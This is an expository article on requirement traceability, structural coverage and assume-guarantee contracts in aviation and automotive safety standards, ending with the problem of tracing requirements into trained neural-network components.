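# Requirement traceability and compositional assurance for systems with learned components

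## What a trace from hazard to code has to show

Requirement traceability means recording the links between a project's hazards, requirements, design, code and tests, so that an engineer can trace a hazard through to the code and tests and back again. Compositional assurance means assessing a large system's components separately, then showing that the results together establish that the system is safe. Makers of aircraft and cars rely on both because nobody can examine a modern flight-control or braking system as a whole.

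Requirement traceability and compositional assurance were developed for software that people write. An engineer decides what a component should do, a programmer writes code that does it, and a reviewer can point to the lines responsible. A learned component has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written design. Regulators, manufacturers and researchers are still working out what evidence could replace those lines, and any substitute has to establish what the conventional trace does. DO-178C defines that trace for airborne software, and ISO 26262 defines it for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles.

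### From a hazard to an assurance level

The work starts with hazard analysis, before any software exists. Engineers ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped working or worked at the wrong moment. The US National Academies' review *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists the next steps. Engineers estimate the likelihood and consequences of each hazard, devise safeguards, write safety requirements that specify those safeguards, and design the system to meet them. They then verify and validate the system, monitor it in service, and document the process for the certifying authority.

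In civil aviation, the severity of a failure determines how rare it has to be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes the limits in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular accompanies the FAA rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which standardised the criteria for assessing systems on transport aeroplanes, including flight controls and engine installations. The last column of the table below gives the software level that normally goes with each severity class.

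| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; distress, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
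| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

Engineers calculate each probability as a fleet average, dividing the number of times they predict the condition will occur during the operating life of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. At 10⁻⁹, nobody should expect the condition to occur even once. The FAA treats the figures as guidelines, and meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. Engineers must also assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and no such failure may be catastrophic.

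Failure rates suit parts that wear out. The maker of a valve can run a thousand valves and count the failures. Software doesn't wear out, but it misbehaves when someone has made a mistake in a requirement, a design or a line of code, and that mistake is present from the first flight. The FAA calls such a mistake an error and distinguishes it from a failure. Exhaustive tests can find the errors in a simple device, but an integrated system has too many states to test this way. Its developers instead use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected their errors. This work has to be more rigorous when the possible harm is more severe.

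That degree of rigour is the assurance level. Aviation has five design assurance levels (DALs), from A to E. A separate system safety assessment, not the software team, assigns the level, and all later assurance work depends on it. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) is a NASA study that reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C. It points out that if assessors wrongly assign Level D to software that could bring down an aircraft, the developers can meet every Level D objective and still be more likely to miss a critical error than if they had worked to Level A.

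### The V-model and the safety case

Engineers usually draw the development process as a letter V. Requirements and design run down the left side, from the whole vehicle to individual software units. Implementation sits at the bottom. Verification and validation run up the right side, with each kind of test opposite the requirements it checks, so unit tests are level with the detailed design and flight tests are level with the requirements on the aircraft. Verification shows that the system meets its requirements, and validation shows that it suits its intended use. Trace links run down the left side and across the V, connecting each requirement to its refinement and its test.

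A safety case organises the same material differently, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each claim rests on evidence or on smaller claims, and the author must state the assumptions and explain why the support is sufficient. The common definition also requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Holloway and Graydon sensibly leave those adjectives out, because a bad safety case is still a safety case and assessors need a word for it. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, bases its whole evaluation on safety cases.

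DO-178C contains objectives but no explicit argument. When Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument, they found that at Level D the top claim, that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety, depends on two others. The software's high-level requirements must satisfactorily refine the system requirements, and the executable code must satisfactorily refine the high-level requirements. Planning, configuration control and quality assurance provide confidence in those two claims. At the stricter levels, they counted even the low-level requirements as support for that confidence, after DO-178C experts agreed with the choice. On that reading, the intermediate steps of a trace are meant to increase confidence in the link from requirements to executable code.

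### One requirement, down to a test and back

RTCA, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed DO-178C in 2011. According to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the standard consists of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that the objectives have been met. A developer has to meet the objectives but can propose different activities for doing so, subject to the authority's approval.

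The ground spoilers of an airliner make a convenient example. These panels rise from the top of the wing after touchdown, destroy its lift and press the wheels onto the runway so that the brakes can work. If they rose in flight, the aircraft could fall out of the sky. Suppose the safety assessors class that event as catastrophic and assign the software to DAL A. The chain could then look like this (the wording and numbers are invented):

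| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The ground spoilers extend in flight. |
| System requirement | The spoilers shall extend only when the pilot has armed them and the aircraft is on the ground. |
| High-level requirement | The software shall command extension when, and only when, the spoilers are armed and either both main landing-gear legs carry load or the main wheels turn faster than a set speed. |
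| Low-level requirement | Every 20 milliseconds, set `extend` to true if `armed` is true and at least one of `gear` and `wheels` is true; otherwise set it to false. |
| Source code | `extend := armed and (gear or wheels);` |
| Test | Inputs: spoilers armed, gear unloaded, wheels still. Expected result: `extend` is false. |

Aircraft engineers derive the system requirement from the hazard and allocate part of it to software. The software team first has to turn "on the ground" into something a computer can detect, then record the result as a high-level requirement. Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* describes high-level requirements as the intended behaviour of the software at its boundary with the system. At every level from D to A, the developers have to show that these requirements comply with the system requirements, trace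 to them, and are accurate and consistent. From Level C upwards, they also have to show that a test could verify each requirement, that the requirements follow the project's writing standards, and that any algorithms are accurate.

A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from it. Here it specifies the cycle time and the logic. The trace continues with one line of code and then the tests. Test engineers take the expected results from the requirements, because results copied from the code would confirm whatever the code does. They write tests for the normal range and robustness tests for abnormal inputs, such as an impossible wheel-speed reading.

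The developers record each of these links as trace data. A link is useful only if it identifies a fixed version of the item at each end, which is why DO-178C applies configuration management even at Level D. If someone changes the wheel speed set in the high-level requirement and nobody updates the test, the database will still link the two, but the test will no longer verify the requirement.

By reading the chain forwards, an assessor can confirm that every requirement has an implementation and a test. Reading it backwards reveals code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer left in a routine that extends the spoilers when a maintenance switch closes. No requirement mentions it, so no test exercises it, and the forward trace looks complete. An assessor will find it only by starting from the code and looking for the requirement behind it. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022),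 in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, stress that links in both directions are mandatory whether a team uses waterfall, agile, model-based or any other development method.

Some requirements legitimately have no parent. Suppose the load sensor on the landing gear flickers at touchdown, and the designer adds a rule that the software accepts a new reading only after it has persisted for five cycles. Because the system requirement didn't call for this rule, DO-178C classes it as a derived requirement and obliges the developers to pass it to the people who run the system safety assessment. AFuzion's *DO-178C Software Requirements for Avionics Engineers and Managers*, guidance from a training and consulting firm, explains that a requirement without a parent needs additional safety review. Five cycles take a tenth of a second, in which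 an aircraft landing at 70 metres per second covers seven metres of runway. A more cautious designer might wait a full second, which would use seventy metres. The safety assessors can tell whether the runway calculation allows for that distance, which the software team has no way of knowing.

Undocumented derived requirements leave a gap that is hard to see. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that any non-trivial program has structure that its top-level specification does not determine. If nobody documents that structure as a requirement, nobody writes a test for it, and a check of tests against requirements finds nothing missing.

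A project's level determines how much of this chain it has to build. DO-178C has seven development objectives, and Dmitriev and colleagues show that Level D keeps four of them: high-level requirements, the reporting of derived high-level requirements, a software architecture, and executable code loaded in the target computer. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or source code, so its trace runs straight from the high-level requirement to the executable program. Level C requires the intermediate steps as well. Level B mostly adds independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the verification. Holloway and Graydon count ten objectives that gain this requirement, not counting any that concern test coverage. Level A requires independence for more objectives and adds the strictest coverage measure.

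### Measuring how much of the code the tests reach

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirement-based tests have run. Engineers measure it after checking that every requirement has tests, and they have to explain any code that did not run. The tests may be incomplete, or a requirement may be missing. The code may be dead and due for removal, or the developers may have deactivated it deliberately, in which case they have to show that it cannot run by accident. Coverage adds evidence from execution to the backward trace, and it would reveal the forgotten maintenance routine even if a reviewer had missed it.

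| Objective | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the high-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests execute every statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests exercise the data and control links between components | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests drive every decision to true and to false | Yes | Yes | No | No |
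| Tests achieve modified condition/decision coverage | Yes | No | No | No |

Hayhurst and colleagues wrote their tutorial for DO-178B, the previous edition, and DO-178C keeps the same assignment of these measures to levels.

The spoiler code shows how the coverage measures differ. It contains one decision, `armed and (gear or wheels)`, with three true-or-false conditions. A single test executes the statement and gives full statement coverage. Decision coverage needs one test where the decision is true and one where it is false. Tests 1 and 2 in the table below meet that requirement, but both would also pass if the programmer had written only `armed`.

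Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For three conditions, four tests are enough:

| Test | Armed | Gear | Wheels | Extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True |
| 2 | False | True | False | False |
| 3 | True | False | False | False |
| 4 | True | False | True | True |

Between tests 1 and 2 only `armed` changes, and the outcome changes with it. Tests 1 and 3 isolate `gear` in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate `wheels`. For a decision with *n* conditions, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. With three conditions the minimum is four tests instead of eight. With ten it is eleven instead of 1,024, which is why the standard requires MC/DC rather than every combination.

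A smaller test set can miss faults. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes `(armed and gear) or wheels`, all four tests still pass. Leaving the brackets out in C has the same effect. The tests even achieve full MC/DC of the faulty code, because each condition still changes the outcome in one pair. The correct and faulty versions differ only when the spoilers are unarmed and the wheels are turning, and no test in the table has that combination. An aircraft with the faulty version would raise its spoilers during the take-off run. Replacing test 2 with one in which the spoilers are unarmed, the gear unloaded and the wheels turning exposes the fault. The new set also satisfies MC/DC for the correct code, because tests 2 and 4 now isolate `armed`.

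So two sets of tests can both reach 100 per cent coverage while only one of them finds a dangerous error. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against the phrase "MC/DC testing" because coverage is a measure of tests and cannot generate good ones. A tester who took the words "only when armed" seriously would have tried unarmed spoilers with turning wheels, whatever the coverage tool reported. Full coverage supports the narrower claim that the requirement-based tests have missed little or no code. Even that claim depends on the software's behaviour being determined by its branches and decisions, and Dmitriev and colleagues observe that a neural network's behaviour is not.

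### The same chain in a car

ISO 26262 follows the same pattern with different names. One example of a hazard is an electric power steering motor turning the wheels without the driver's request. Engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how well a driver could control the outcome. The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). Unwanted steering at speed gets the worst rating on all three scales, so it is assigned ASIL D.

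The result is a safety goal for the vehicle: the steering shall not apply torque that the driver has not requested. A functal safety concept then specifies how the system will achieve the goal, without naming any technology. For example, the system might detect unwanted torque and remove power from the motor before the car leaves its lane. The technical safety concept assigns these functions to specific parts, such as a second torque sensor, a monitoring processor and a relay. The software requirements follow from the technical safety concept. One might require the monitor to compare actual with requested torque every two milliseconds and open the relay after three mismatches in a row. The trace then goes down to units of code and up through unit, integration and vehicle tests. Structural coverage plays the same role as in aviation, but ISO 26262 grades its methods by how strongly it recommends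 them, and it highly recommends MC/DC only at ASIL D.

Work at ASIL D is expensive, and the standard offers a way to reduce how much of a system needs it. ASIL decomposition replaces one requirement with two redundant requirements on separate elements, each with a lower level. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, or one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. Engineers write the first case as B(D) + B(D), where the letter in brackets preserves the level of the original goal. They still integrate the two elements to ASIL D rigour, and the numerical targets for random hardware failure stay where they were. (Engineers can state a split of this sort more exactly as contracts, each of which pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee.)

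The reduction is valid only if the two elements are independent, and engineers have to demonstrate this by searching for causes that could disable both. A shared power supply is an obvious cause, but a shared software library or a misunderstanding common to both design teams is harder to find. Running the same program on two processors does not protect against an error in the program. If two fully independent hardware channels each fail in a given hour with probability 10⁻⁴, both fail in that hour with probability 10⁻⁸. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels, the probability of losing both rises to about 10⁻⁶.

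Proposals to apply decomposition inside neural networks must show that the decomposed parts are independent. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) sketches a driving system in which each type of sensor has its own encoder, and compares the encoders to redundant subsystems under ISO 26262. But the encoders all feed one shared internal representation, so an error there reaches every output. The proposal is a concept without experiments, and it leaves verifying independence to future work.

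ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, but a car can also do harm when nothing has malfunctioned. A working camera whose software meets every requirement can miss a pedestrian against a low sun, or an emergency-braking system can mistake an overhead sign for an obstacle. ISO 21448, published in 2022 as *Safety of the intended functionality*, addresses hazards that come from limits in how a function was specified or built, and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as the low sun, that turn a limit into dangerous behaviour. They sort scenarios by whether each is known and whether it is hazardous, then work to shrink both hazardous groups. For the known hazardous scenarios, they can change the design or restrict its use. They can only search for the unknown ones through varied testing and driving. Trace links cannot lead them to these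 scenarios, because a link needs a requirement at one end.

The operational design domain (ODD) provides the boundary that such a search needs. The ODD is the stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is meant to work. The National Academies give the example of an automated driving system that operates only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. Every claim in that system's safety case holds within those limits, and the case also has to show how the car will detect that it is leaving them.

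### What a complete trace leaves unproved

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway, fast and with a tailwind. Its ground-spoiler logic resembled the example above. The spoilers could extend only if both main gear legs carried load or the wheels were turning above a set speed. The crew had banked slightly for an expected crosswind, so the right wheels touched first and the left leg stayed unloaded for about nine seconds. The wheels aquaplaned and did not spin up, so the spoilers stayed down until the left leg carried load. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The software met its requirements, which were meant to prevent the spoilers from extending in the air but made too little allowance for a landing like this one.

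Tracing inside the software would not have revealed the problem. Holloway and Graydon point out that if the system requirements are bad, a team that follows DO-178C may produce a correct implementation of bad requirements. The standard's inference from correctness to safety assumes that a separate process has supplied every requirement needed for safety. The two also note that no objective in DO-178C directly requires developers to show that their high-level or low-level requirements are complete. Some reviewers evidently ask for this anyway, which Holloway and Graydon suggest may be one reason the reported effort of gaining approval varies so much.

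A complete trace also does not show that the software meets a failure rate. Testing could do so in principle, but if failures arrive at a constant rate, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours of representative operation without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying three thousand hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate them. Regulators have therefore accepted confidence in the development process instead. During a rule proposal in 2016, Airbus objected to treating an assurance level as though it were a safety objective. EASA replied that, for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, for example DAL A. This translation is a convention for setting how much effort developers must make, and nobody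 has measured that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours because of it.

The convention has worked well enough in aviation, but the reasons for it are hard to recover. Holloway and Graydon looked in DO-178C and its supporting document for explanations of why each group of objectives suffices for the claim above it, and in most cases found none. The committee that wrote the standard largely agreed that the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less on why, and least of all on why each belonged to its particular level. This matters mainly to a team that cannot meet an objective and wants to offer other evidence in its place, because the team first has to establish what the objective contributed. Researchers at the University of York and QinetiQ did this for DO-178B when they argued that formal proof could be at least as convincing as the testing it replaced. They submitted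 their results to the committee, and the working group that received them later wrote DO-333, the supplement on formal methods.

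## Splitting a system requirement into component contracts

A trace link records that a component requirement came from a system requirement, but not whether the component requirements together are enough to meet the system requirement. Reviewers often judge this by reading the requirements, but engineers can calculate it if the requirements are written as contracts.

A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a component's surroundings and G is what the component guarantees while A holds. Datasheets already have this form. For example, a pump delivers its rated flow if the supply voltage and fluid temperature stay within stated limits. To split a system requirement, engineers write a contract for each component, then prove that any components meeting those contracts will together meet the system requirement.

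### A car that has to stop

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. Three suppliers build the perception system, the brake controller and the brakes, under these invented contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Daylight and clear air | Each distance estimate is within 2 m of the true distance |
| Brake controller | None | Braking starts within 0.5 s of the estimate falling to 38 m |
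| Brakes | Dry road | Deceleration is at least 8 m/s² from the start of braking until the car stops |

The system contract assumes daylight, clear air, a dry road, a speed of 20 m/s and an obstacle more than 40 m away when the car first detects it. It guarantees that the car stops short of the obstacle.

To check the split, engineers take the worst value that each contract permits. When the estimate falls to 38 m, the obstacle may be only 36 m away. The car covers 10 m in the half second before braking starts, which leaves 26 m. Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), which is 25 m here, so the car stops at least 1 m short of the obstacle.

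### Satisfaction, refinement and composition

Contract theory describes a component by its behaviours. A behaviour is a complete record of every variable over time, such as one whole approach to the obstacle with the true distance, the estimate and the speed at each instant. A component M is the set of behaviours it can exhibit, and A and G are sets of behaviours too. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, give definitions that amount to the following, where ¬A means every behaviour outside A:

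| Relation | Formula |
|---|---|
| M satisfies (A, G) | M ∩ A ⊆ G |
| (A₁, G₁) refines (A₂, G₂) | A₂ ⊆ A₁ and G₁ ∪ ¬A₁ ⊆ G₂ ∪ ¬A₂ |
| (A, G) is the composition of (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) | G = (G₁ ∪ ¬A₁) ∩ (G₂ ∪ ¬A₂) and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬G |

Satisfaction places no duty on a component whose assumption fails. If the perception system misjudges a distance by 10 m in fog, it has still kept its contract, because the contract assumed clear air. (A learned perception system may be able to keep its bound only with some probability, which calls for a different kind of proof.)

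Engineers use refinement to determine when one part can replace another. A camera system that stays within 1.5 m in light rain as well as in clear air assumes less and guarantees more than the contract in the table, so it can go into the car without any new proof about the brakes.

The composed guarantee requires both components to satisfy their contracts. The composed assumption contains the behaviours allowed by both components' assumptions, plus ¬G, the behaviours in which some component violates its contract. Adding behaviours weakens the assumption, which is safe here because components that satisfy their contracts never produce the added ones. As a result, one component's guarantee can cover part of another's assumption, and the environment has to satisfy only the rest. A split is valid if the composition of the component contracts refines the system contract.

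If the carmaker has already chosen the brake controller and the brakes, engineers can also work backwards to find what the perception system must guarantee. The weakest perception contract that still keeps the car safe is the quotient of the system contract by the other two components' contracts. Those components leave 38 − 10 − 25 = 3 m, so the estimate may exceed the true distance by anything less than 3 m. A supplier that guarantees an overestimate of at most 2 m leaves a 1 m margin. Underestimates don't threaten this requirement because they only make the car brake early.

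### The assume-guarantee rule

Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, state the simplest rule for proving a property P of a system with two components, M₁ and M₂:

1. M₁ satisfies P under assumption A.
2. M₂ guarantees A without any assumption of its own.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

In the car, M₁ is the controller with its brakes, M₂ is the perception system, A is the 2 m bound and P is stopping short, all within the conditions the system contract assumes. The rule is sound because every behaviour of the combined system belongs to both M₁ and M₂. Everything in M₂ lies in A by the second premise, and everything in M₁ ∩ A lies in P by the first, so M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ P.

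This argument goes in one direction, from perception to braking, but components often depend on each other. Hard braking pitches a car's nose down and tilts its camera. The perception team might therefore guarantee accurate estimates only if the braking is smooth, while the brake team guarantees smooth braking only if the estimates are accurate. Together, these contracts don't ensure either accurate estimates or smooth braking. If the estimates are inaccurate and the braking is rough from the start, both assumptions are false, so neither component has broken its contract.

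According to *A Logical View of Composition*, this circular rule is unsound in general, but sound for safety properties (which require that something bad never happens) under additional hypotheses. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) strengthen the contract by requiring the guarantee to stay true for at least one step longer than the assumption. Each component must then meet its guarantee at the first step, whatever the other does. If both guarantees have held up to step *k*, so have both assumptions, and both guarantees therefore hold at step *k* + 1. By induction, they always hold. A camera could plausibly meet this condition, because braking at one instant disturbs the next frame, not the current one.

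The induction does not work for guarantees about what will eventually happen. Suppose two computers are each required to send a start signal eventually, provided the other does. Both can wait forever, and there is no step at which either first fails to meet its requirement. The algorithm of Incer and colleagues avoids circular cases by returning an error when two components drive each other's inputs and their assumptions depend on those inputs.

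### Finding the contract that failed

If the perception error rises to 4 m, the obstacle may be 34 m away when the estimate falls to 38 m. In that case, only 24 m remain when braking starts, but the car needs 25 m to stop. It reaches the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 24) = 4 m/s.

An investigator with recordings of the true distance, the estimate, the brake command and the speed can check each guarantee separately. The controller acted within 0.5 s and the brakes delivered 8 m/s², but the estimate was off by 4 m, so the perception component violated its contract. The investigator can then follow the trace from the system requirement to the 2 m requirement on perception, and from there to the design and to the tests that should have exposed the error.

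Before blaming the supplier, the investigator has to check that the perception system's assumption held. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, apply such a rule to a simulated warehouse robot. They count a failure against a component only if its assumption had held up to that moment. If another component had already broken the assumption, they assign the failure to that other component. For example, the robot's camera and laser scanner locate people accurately only while the robot turns slowly, so if the controller turns the robot too fast, the perception error counts against the controller. Similarly, if the car hit the obstacle in fog, the perception system did not violate its contract, and the investigator has to find out why the car was driving itself in fog. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes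 a diagnosis method based on component contracts and implemented in Pacti, the software tool that Incer and colleagues introduced.

Many contract breaches cause no collision. An error of 2.5 m would leave half a metre to spare. If the brakes can decelerate the car at 10 m/s², it stops 4 m short even when the estimate is off by 4 m, so a test fleet with good brakes and new tyres might never hit anything. Comparing the fleet's recordings with the contracts would still reveal the fault.

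### What the split buys

The most immediate benefit is commercial. Once the carmaker has proved that the three contracts refine the system contract, it can send them to three suppliers who never see one another's designs. Each supplier has to show only that its part satisfies its contract.

How a supplier should show that a component meets its contract is less settled than the algebra suggests. A contract covers every behaviour that its assumption admits, but a test covers only one. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) lists as an open question whether testing can be soundly extended from simple properties to contracts. Statistics gives a weaker result. If *N* independent runs, drawn from the conditions of use, all satisfy a requirement, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a violation per run is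 at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*). Damera and colleagues apply this to 30 runs of their robot without a violation and get a bound of 9.5 per cent.

Contracts also limit the work that follows a change. Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020) observe in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* that conventional formal verification of a whole system has to start from scratch after even a minuscule change to one component. With contracts, a new camera that keeps the 2 m bound needs verification only against its own contract. A change that breaks a contract requires more work. If the brakes guarantee only 7.5 m/s², the car needs 26.7 m to stop and ends up 0.7 m past the obstacle's position. The engineers would have to redo the calculation, perhaps with braking starting at 39 m, and re-verify the brake controller, but they could leave the perception system alone.

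The proofs are smaller as well. Model checking examines every state a system can reach, and the number of joint states grows as the product of the components' states. Three components with a thousand states each can have a billion joint states. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu point out that the rule can always be applied in principle, since M₂ itself can serve as the assumption A, but the proof gets smaller only if A is much smaller than M₂ and still strong enough to prove P. They call finding such an assumption by hand "highly non-trivial" and review methods in which a learning algorithm generates an assumption, a model checker searches for a counterexample, and the algorithm tries again.

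### Tools for computing contracts

Several tools, including OCRA, AGREE and CHASE, check whether an engineer's contracts refine the higher-level contract. The open-source tool Pacti also computes the assembled system's contract in terms of its external inputs and outputs, so an engineer whose design falls short can see what the system does guarantee and by how much it misses the requirement.

In *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024, published in a journal in 2026), Rouquette, Pinto and Incer tried Pacti on two early designs. For a small spacecraft approaching an asteroid, they wrote contracts for tasks such as charging the battery and sending data to Earth, and chained them into a five-step schedule. They then tested 20,000 combinations of spacecraft capabilities and operating requirements, of which only 401 were feasible. The check took a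 little over three minutes, fast enough for engineers to use while they are still negotiating requirements.

Their other case is the fuel system of a hypothetical aircraft, which also carries heat away from the engine and electronics. The fuel has to reach the engine at between 300 and 330 K, and returning fuel has to be within 10 K of the fuel already in the tank. Rouquette and colleagues found no single setting of fuel and air flow that worked at every altitude and thrust with a fixed heat exchanger, but two pump settings seemed to be enough with a controlled one. They then used Pacti with an optimiser to work out how much tolerance each component could have, which affects what suppliers can charge.

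These results depend on the models behind the contracts. Pacti handled only linear inequalities in this work, but heat flow is the product of fuel flow and temperature, so Rouquette and colleagues had to fix the flows and repeat the calculation for each value. They also give the specific heat of jet fuel as 0.2 kJ/(kg K), about a tenth of the real figure. That may be a misprint, but the algebra would not reveal such a mistake, because it checks only whether the contracts fit one another.

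Linear inequalities do not describe the order of events. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), a restricted temporal logic whose clauses specify what holds at the start, what always holds and what keeps recurring. Its example is an emergency-braking system in which a supervisor commands a speed and the vehicle follows it to within 0.5 m/s. The vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is at least 2 m/s, but when no warning is active, the supervisor may command as little as a tenth of the obstacle distance, such as 1.6 m/s for an obstacle 16 m away.

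Neither contract is wrong by itself, but composing them in Pacti introduces a new assumption that the obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever no warning is active. Warnings start only at 15 m, so the combined system works only if the obstacle is never between 15 and 20 m away. A car approaching a parked van has to pass through that range. The composed contract is mathematically correct, but an engineer should treat the new assumption as a defect to repair, for instance by raising the supervisor's minimum command.

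Pacti computed this composition and a related quotient in about a second, but its running time rises steeply with the number of internal variables it has to eliminate. On one family of true-or-false problems, it took 0.06 s for two variables, 27 s for six, and more than ten minutes for eight. Narter and colleagues compared Pacti's method with exact answers on 16,000 random cases and found no unsound results, but its answers were often stricter or vaguer than necessary. An engineer might therefore reject a workable design because the computed contract is too strict.

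### When every component keeps its contract

The car's contracts require perception to estimate the distance to within 2 m, but they don't specify when the estimate must be accurate. The perception team may take it to mean the distance when the camera captured the image, while the brake team takes it to mean the distance when the estimate arrives. If processing takes 0.1 s, the car moves another 2 m in that time. With the permitted 2 m error as well, the obstacle is 34 m away when the controller reads 38 m. The car then hits it at 4 m/s, as it did with the faulty perception system, although this time each supplier can show that its part met its contract.

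Damera and colleagues measured how much such omissions matter. Their robot had to drive to a dock while staying at least 0.40 m from a worker crossing its path. They kept its perception, localisation and drive components fixed and checked 384 candidate controller designs against two versions of the controller's requirement. The first version stated only the mission, and its tests used idealised neighbouring components whose reports were exact and instantaneous. Of the 112 designs that met it, 88 violated the system requirement when the neighbours operated at the limits of their own contracts. The second version came from the quotient. It allowed for errors and delays in the reports and included the neighbours' assumptions, such as a maximum turning rate of 0.8 rad/s while a person was in view. Only 12 designs met this version, and all were safe. However, 24 of the designs that met the mission-only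 version were also safe, so the stricter version rejected at least 12 safe designs.

Ordinary testing did not expose the difference. One of the 88 unsafe designs kept the worker safe in all 30 standard runs of the full simulation. Damera and colleagues then searched for conditions that pushed the neighbouring components towards their permitted limits, and under those conditions the robot came within 0.14 m of the worker. Another controller spun the robot at 1.2 rad/s just before it stopped, although the localisation system is accurate at rest only after turns of up to 1.0 rad/s. This controller passed every mission-only test, but in all nine runs of the full simulation the robot reported that it had docked when it was 0.26 m from the dock.

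Some properties belong to the whole system rather than to any one component. For example, each car in a line travelling at 20 m/s might keep the minimum gap in its contract but slow down by 10 per cent more than the car ahead. If the leader slows by 1 m/s, the tenth car behind it slows by 2.6 m/s and the thirty-second stops. Every car has met its contract, and testing one car behind another would show nothing alarming. Engineers can prevent this by requiring each car to slow down no more than the car ahead, but they must first recognise smooth flow along the line as a system requirement, because composing the existing contracts will not supply it.

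Even a written requirement may not divide between components. In *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems*, Oca, Hermo and Bolotov analyse when a temporal requirement splits into requirements on separate outputs. "Two valves are always open" splits easily, because each valve's controller can keep its own valve open. "At some moment both valves are open together" does not split, because controllers that are each required only to open their own valve at some moment could open them at different times. Their algorithm uses a model checker to find such dependent outputs and group them. The engineers then have to give both valves to one controller, or add a signal between the two controllers and write contracts for it.

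## Finding where a learned component breaks the trace

A supplier can show that written software meets its contract by following each requirement down to code and tests. But suppose the component is a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images for an emergency-braking system. The network computes its output by multiplying and adding numbers in successive layers. Some of these numbers come from the image, and the others, often millions of them, are the network's weights. In supervised training, people label example images with the right answers, and a training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the labels. Engineers then freeze the weights and install the network in the car.

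The top of the trace stays the same, because engineers still identify the hazard of hitting a pedestrian, rate it and write a safety goal. Problems begin when they write the requirement for the network.

### A requirement that is partly in the data

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, assessed whether each clause on software development in ISO 26262 could apply to machine learning. One of their examples is the requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters". A programmer cannot implement it directly because nobody has a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian. A rule that looks for a standing figure with two arms and two legs would miss someone in a wheelchair, half hidden by a parked car. People can still label such images correctly, so the labels determine what counts as a pedestrian where the written requirement does not.

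Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, drew the V-model with question marks where the requirements for machine learning should be, and called the training data the de facto requirements. But a data set is a poor substitute for a specification because, as Salay and Czarnecki point out, a specification covers every input of a given kind, possibly infinitely many, whereas a training set covers only its own examples. If the training set contains no wheelchair users, a reviewer will notice the gap only if they think to look for them. The reviewer also cannot assume that the network will treat similar images alike. Koopman and Wagner show a picture of a bus that a network no longer recognised after changes too small for a person to notice.

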